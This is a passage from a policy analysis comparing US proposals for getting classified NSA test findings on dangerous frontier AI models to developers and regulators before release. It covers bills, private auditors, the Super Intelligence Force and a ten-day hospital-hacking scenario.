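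The value of a second opinion also depends on whether the assessor writes its own tasks. If the benchmark misses ten of every hundred dangerous models, a centre that reruns the same tasks will miss nearly the same ten, while one that writes new tasks might catch several of them. Liu's proposal covers both the standard and how it is applied, which suggests the more useful kind of review, but this would take longer than checking the NSA's calculations.

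She also recommends that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, which would require no clearances. The criteria would be based on function, so a company running a regional power grid could see whether it qualified. An attacker would learn roughly what sort of organisation had early access, but could probably guess that already. Officials could still keep the partners' names secret.

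#### Private auditors

The FRONTIER Act would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years to get an assessment from a licensed private auditor that had shown its independence from the industry. An auditor could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

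The bill asks auditors to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely each is. The likelihood of catastrophe depends partly on who is trying to misuse the model, and the best information on that is often secret. An auditor without a security clearance could approve a model in good faith while the NSA held evidence that the model's safeguards were inadequate. That evidence might later give the Under Secretary grounds to revoke the licence.

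Gottheimer has this gap in mind. The rules could narrow it by requiring each auditor to employ a few people with security clearances, or by having the government give all auditors the same description of the attackers they must assume, much as nuclear plants receive a design basis threat.

### Putting one office in charge

The remaining proposals would change who can act on a finding. Those in the table would give a federal body some power over a release or create a new regulator.

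| Proposal | Who would review models | What could stop a release | Latest public step |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, under Commerce Department rules | Failure to carry out the NSA's recommendations | Introduced 10 November 2026; in two House committees |
| Senate negotiators' plan | Government auditors sent by the Commerce Secretary | Possibly a federal court, at the government's request | Under negotiation in September 2026 |
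| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department | Failure to take part in testing | Sponsors seeking a vote in September 2026 |
| Representative Ted Lieu's bill | Not its main concern | An emergency shutdown order from Homeland Security | Announced July 2026 |
| Senator Maria Cantwell's framework | Government and independent experts, using NIST standards | Failure to pass an audit before release | Published 7 October 2026 |

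The idea predates Mythos. S. 5616, a Senate bill that lapsed in the previous Congress, would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power, according to the bill's contents list published by the US Congress.

The American AI Security Act, from Gottheimer and the New York Republican Mike Lawler, links classified findings to the power to act on them more closely than any other bill. As MeriTalk describes it, developers would have to give the NSA access to a model before first releasing it or after substantially changing it. The review would take 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks. Deployment would generally depend on the developer carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

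Under the bill, a developer would at least learn what it had to change. But the bill would strengthen the concentration of authority that Liu criticises, since the NSA would write the recommendations and might also want the model for itself. In its favour, the bill limits delay by letting the developer deploy if the government doesn't finish in time. That protects companies from an agency that stalls, but it could also allow the release of a dangerous model because a testing team was short of staff.

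The Senate plan would put the Commerce Secretary in charge, with the power to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and to send government auditors to test its products. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan, describes talks on the plan between majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Negotiators were also debating whether officials should have to go to a federal court to block a release.

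A judge could read the classified evidence in private and would not answer to the NSA or the president. That would improve on the June directive against Anthropic, which no court reviewed before the government lifted it. But the company would face the same problem with secret evidence as Ralls. States would again lose authority, because the same part of the plan would stop them from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks.

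*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill the following week. They then left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Trump had said that existing powers were adequate, which Reuters took as a sign that he wouldn't sign new rules. Cantwell may return as chair of the Commerce Committee. Her framework would require developers to give qualified testers the access they need, but her summary doesn't address what the security agencies may tell those testers.

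Lieu's bill would let Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model after its release in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). CISA, which warns hospitals and power companies, is part of that department, so its staff would be close to the person giving the order. Such an order would do little about open-weight models.

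#### The National Cyber Director

Another candidate is the National Cyber Director, who already has an office in the White House. Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, proposes that Congress give the director "lead responsibility" for responding to emerging cyber risks and some authority over what agencies spend on them. He takes the wording from the statute for the US Trade Representative, whose office Congress strengthened over two decades because it didn't want foreign policy to dominate trade.

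His evidence is the confusion in May 2026, when Trump canceled the signing of an earlier version of the AI order hours before the ceremony. Neither the Treasury Secretary, who had pushed for the order, nor the National Cyber Director was told in advance. Someone with clear responsibility might have settled the disagreement sooner.

The office has only 85 staff, and Trump's budget would cut its funding by $3 million, so Frazier's plan would require more people with technical knowledge. A more basic difficulty is that presidents choose whose advice they listen to. Frazier cites an analysis by John Costello and Mark Montgomery which found that the director's effectiveness depends on the president's confidence. A statute that makes other agencies send the director their papers can't make the president read the director's advice. Frazier's plan would also leave biology and chemistry without a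 lead official.

#### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 Trump chose a broader arrangement, the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton that reports to the president and his chief of staff. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

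Clayton has better access to secret findings than almost anyone in government, because his main job is to oversee the intelligence agencies. The other leaders could receive a finding if he or the NSA decided they needed it. Public accounts of the charter describe a review of AI risks and of how the government learns about hacks and other incidents, with recommendations for improving its response under existing powers. They don't mention any right for the force to see every test result, or any duty to pass one to a developer or regulator.

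The force adopted its charter on 15 October, so its 120-day period ends around 12 February 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, jailbreaks and similar problems. The leaders had told companies that week that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated. Nobody has announced a matching deadline for the government to notify the companies.

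The Justice Department has since formed its own task force, which includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division. It will be the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). That could help intelligence about a foreign group misusing a model reach prosecutors who can act on it, though prosecutors usually get involved after the harm has occurred.

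The arrangement's main advantage is speed, since an intelligence chief who hears something alarming can take it straight to the president. But it gives the person who supplies the intelligence a leading role in the policy. The law on foreign takeovers avoids this by denying the same official a vote. Clayton also has a mandate to keep America ahead, so he might discount a finding that would delay a leading American model. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the risk of not being first is high". He argued in the same interview that being first would make it easier to deal with the risks.

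Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer in Protect Democracy's suit over the secret testing framework, told Marcus that terms known only to a few powerful people are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". She was criticizing the framework, but a small group reporting to the president raises the same concern. Publishing an unclassified version of the February report would partly address it.

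#### The Accord's outside auditors

Clayton and the National Cyber Director run a working group on the voluntary White House Accord. Task force members met the signatories on 3 December. CNA reports that the companies will announce by 31 December how their internal controls will monitor models, including for access to computer systems "in unexpected ways", and will have minimum standards for those controls a month later.

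The companies choose and pay the Accord's outside auditors, who have no announced right to see classified findings. A government agency could sponsor them for clearances, but until one does, an auditor will know about a classified test only what the company is able and willing to repeat. The auditors may be more useful as a source of information for the government. An auditor that found a company's controls failing could write a report that belonged to the company and that both regulators and the NSA could lawfully read.

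### Ten days before a release

Suppose that on day 0 NSA testers find that an unreleased model can use one stolen password to take control of a hospital's network in seven of ten attempts. The model exploits a flaw in common login software that the software's maker doesn't know about. The developer, which voluntarily gave the NSA access to the model, plans to release it publicly on day 10. The NSA classifies the report as Secret and bars anyone from sharing it further without the agency's permission.

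The table assumes that people act as fast as each design reasonably allows. Where no rule sets a time, the days are guesses.

| Design | Who knows, and by which day | Who can act before day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of December 2026 | The NSA on day 0; the developer whenever the NSA thinks it appropriate | The developer or the Commerce Department, if told |
| Cleared staff and director at the developer | One or two people on day 1, if the NSA shares the report | The developer, on their advice |
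| Clearances sought on day 0 | Possibly a few executives on day 3, through a temporary clearance; otherwise nobody new | The developer, if the briefing takes place |
| Liaison officer at CAISI | CAISI's cleared staff on day 1; the developer on day 2 or day 8 | The developer |
| Statutory duty with a 30-day limit | CAISI by day 30 | Nobody new |
| Statutory duty with a two-day limit for serious findings | CAISI and the developer by day 2 | The developer; Commerce, if CAISI alerts it |
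| Liu's research centres | The centre on day 0 if it took part in the test; the agencies get its review on about day 7 | The developer, if told |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA on day 0; the developer when it receives recommendations | The NSA, in effect |
| Commerce Secretary and a court | Commerce on day 2, if the NSA tells it; a judge on about day 5 | The judge, at the government's request |
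| Super Intelligence Force | Clayton and the president on day 1 | The president, through agencies with legal powers |
| Accord auditor | Only after the developer knows and may repeat it | The developer's board |

The liaison officer's two dates come from the tearline rules. If the officer asks for a summary on day 1 and the NSA treats the matter as an imminent threat, an answer is due on day 2. But a model that nobody can use yet may not count as an imminent threat. An ordinary request could take until day 8. The developer could still postpone the release then, but would have little chance of training and testing a new filter before it.

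The summary's content matters as much as its timing. An executive would probably wait if told that the model can take control of some hospital networks without help, but might not if told only that it has significant cyber capability, because the company's own tests will already have shown that.

Under the American AI Security Act, the result depends on when the review began. If the developer submitted its model 20 days before the finding, the first 30 days of review would end on day 10, the planned release date, and the NSA could use the extension to hold the model until day 40. If the review began 50 days before the finding and the NSA had already taken its extension, the full review period would end on day 10. The testers would then have to turn the finding into recommendations within ten days or let the release go ahead.

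A court could probably act in time. In an emergency, federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, normally for up to 14 days, so an order on day 9 could last until day 23. The government's lawyers would need a declaration from the NSA. The Commerce Secretary would have to know about the finding to ask for one, and the Senate plan as reported doesn't say who would tell him.

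The route through the president is the quickest and the least predictable. Clayton could brief him on day 1, and the Commerce Department could send the developer an export-control letter on day 2, like the one it sent Anthropic in June. The president could also decide to let the release go ahead, and civilian bodies might not find out that he had made a choice.

None of these designs would by itself get the software fixed. If the NSA wanted to keep the flaw for its own use, it would have a reason to tell the developer as little as possible, because the developer's engineers might work out what the model had found. A cleared employee or a liaison officer would then receive no report. Liu's research centre would know what the test found from day 0 if its staff had taken part, but they would need the NSA's permission to tell anyone else. Only the two-day duty would require the NSA to warn CAISI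 and the developer, and the summary it sent them could leave out the name of the software.
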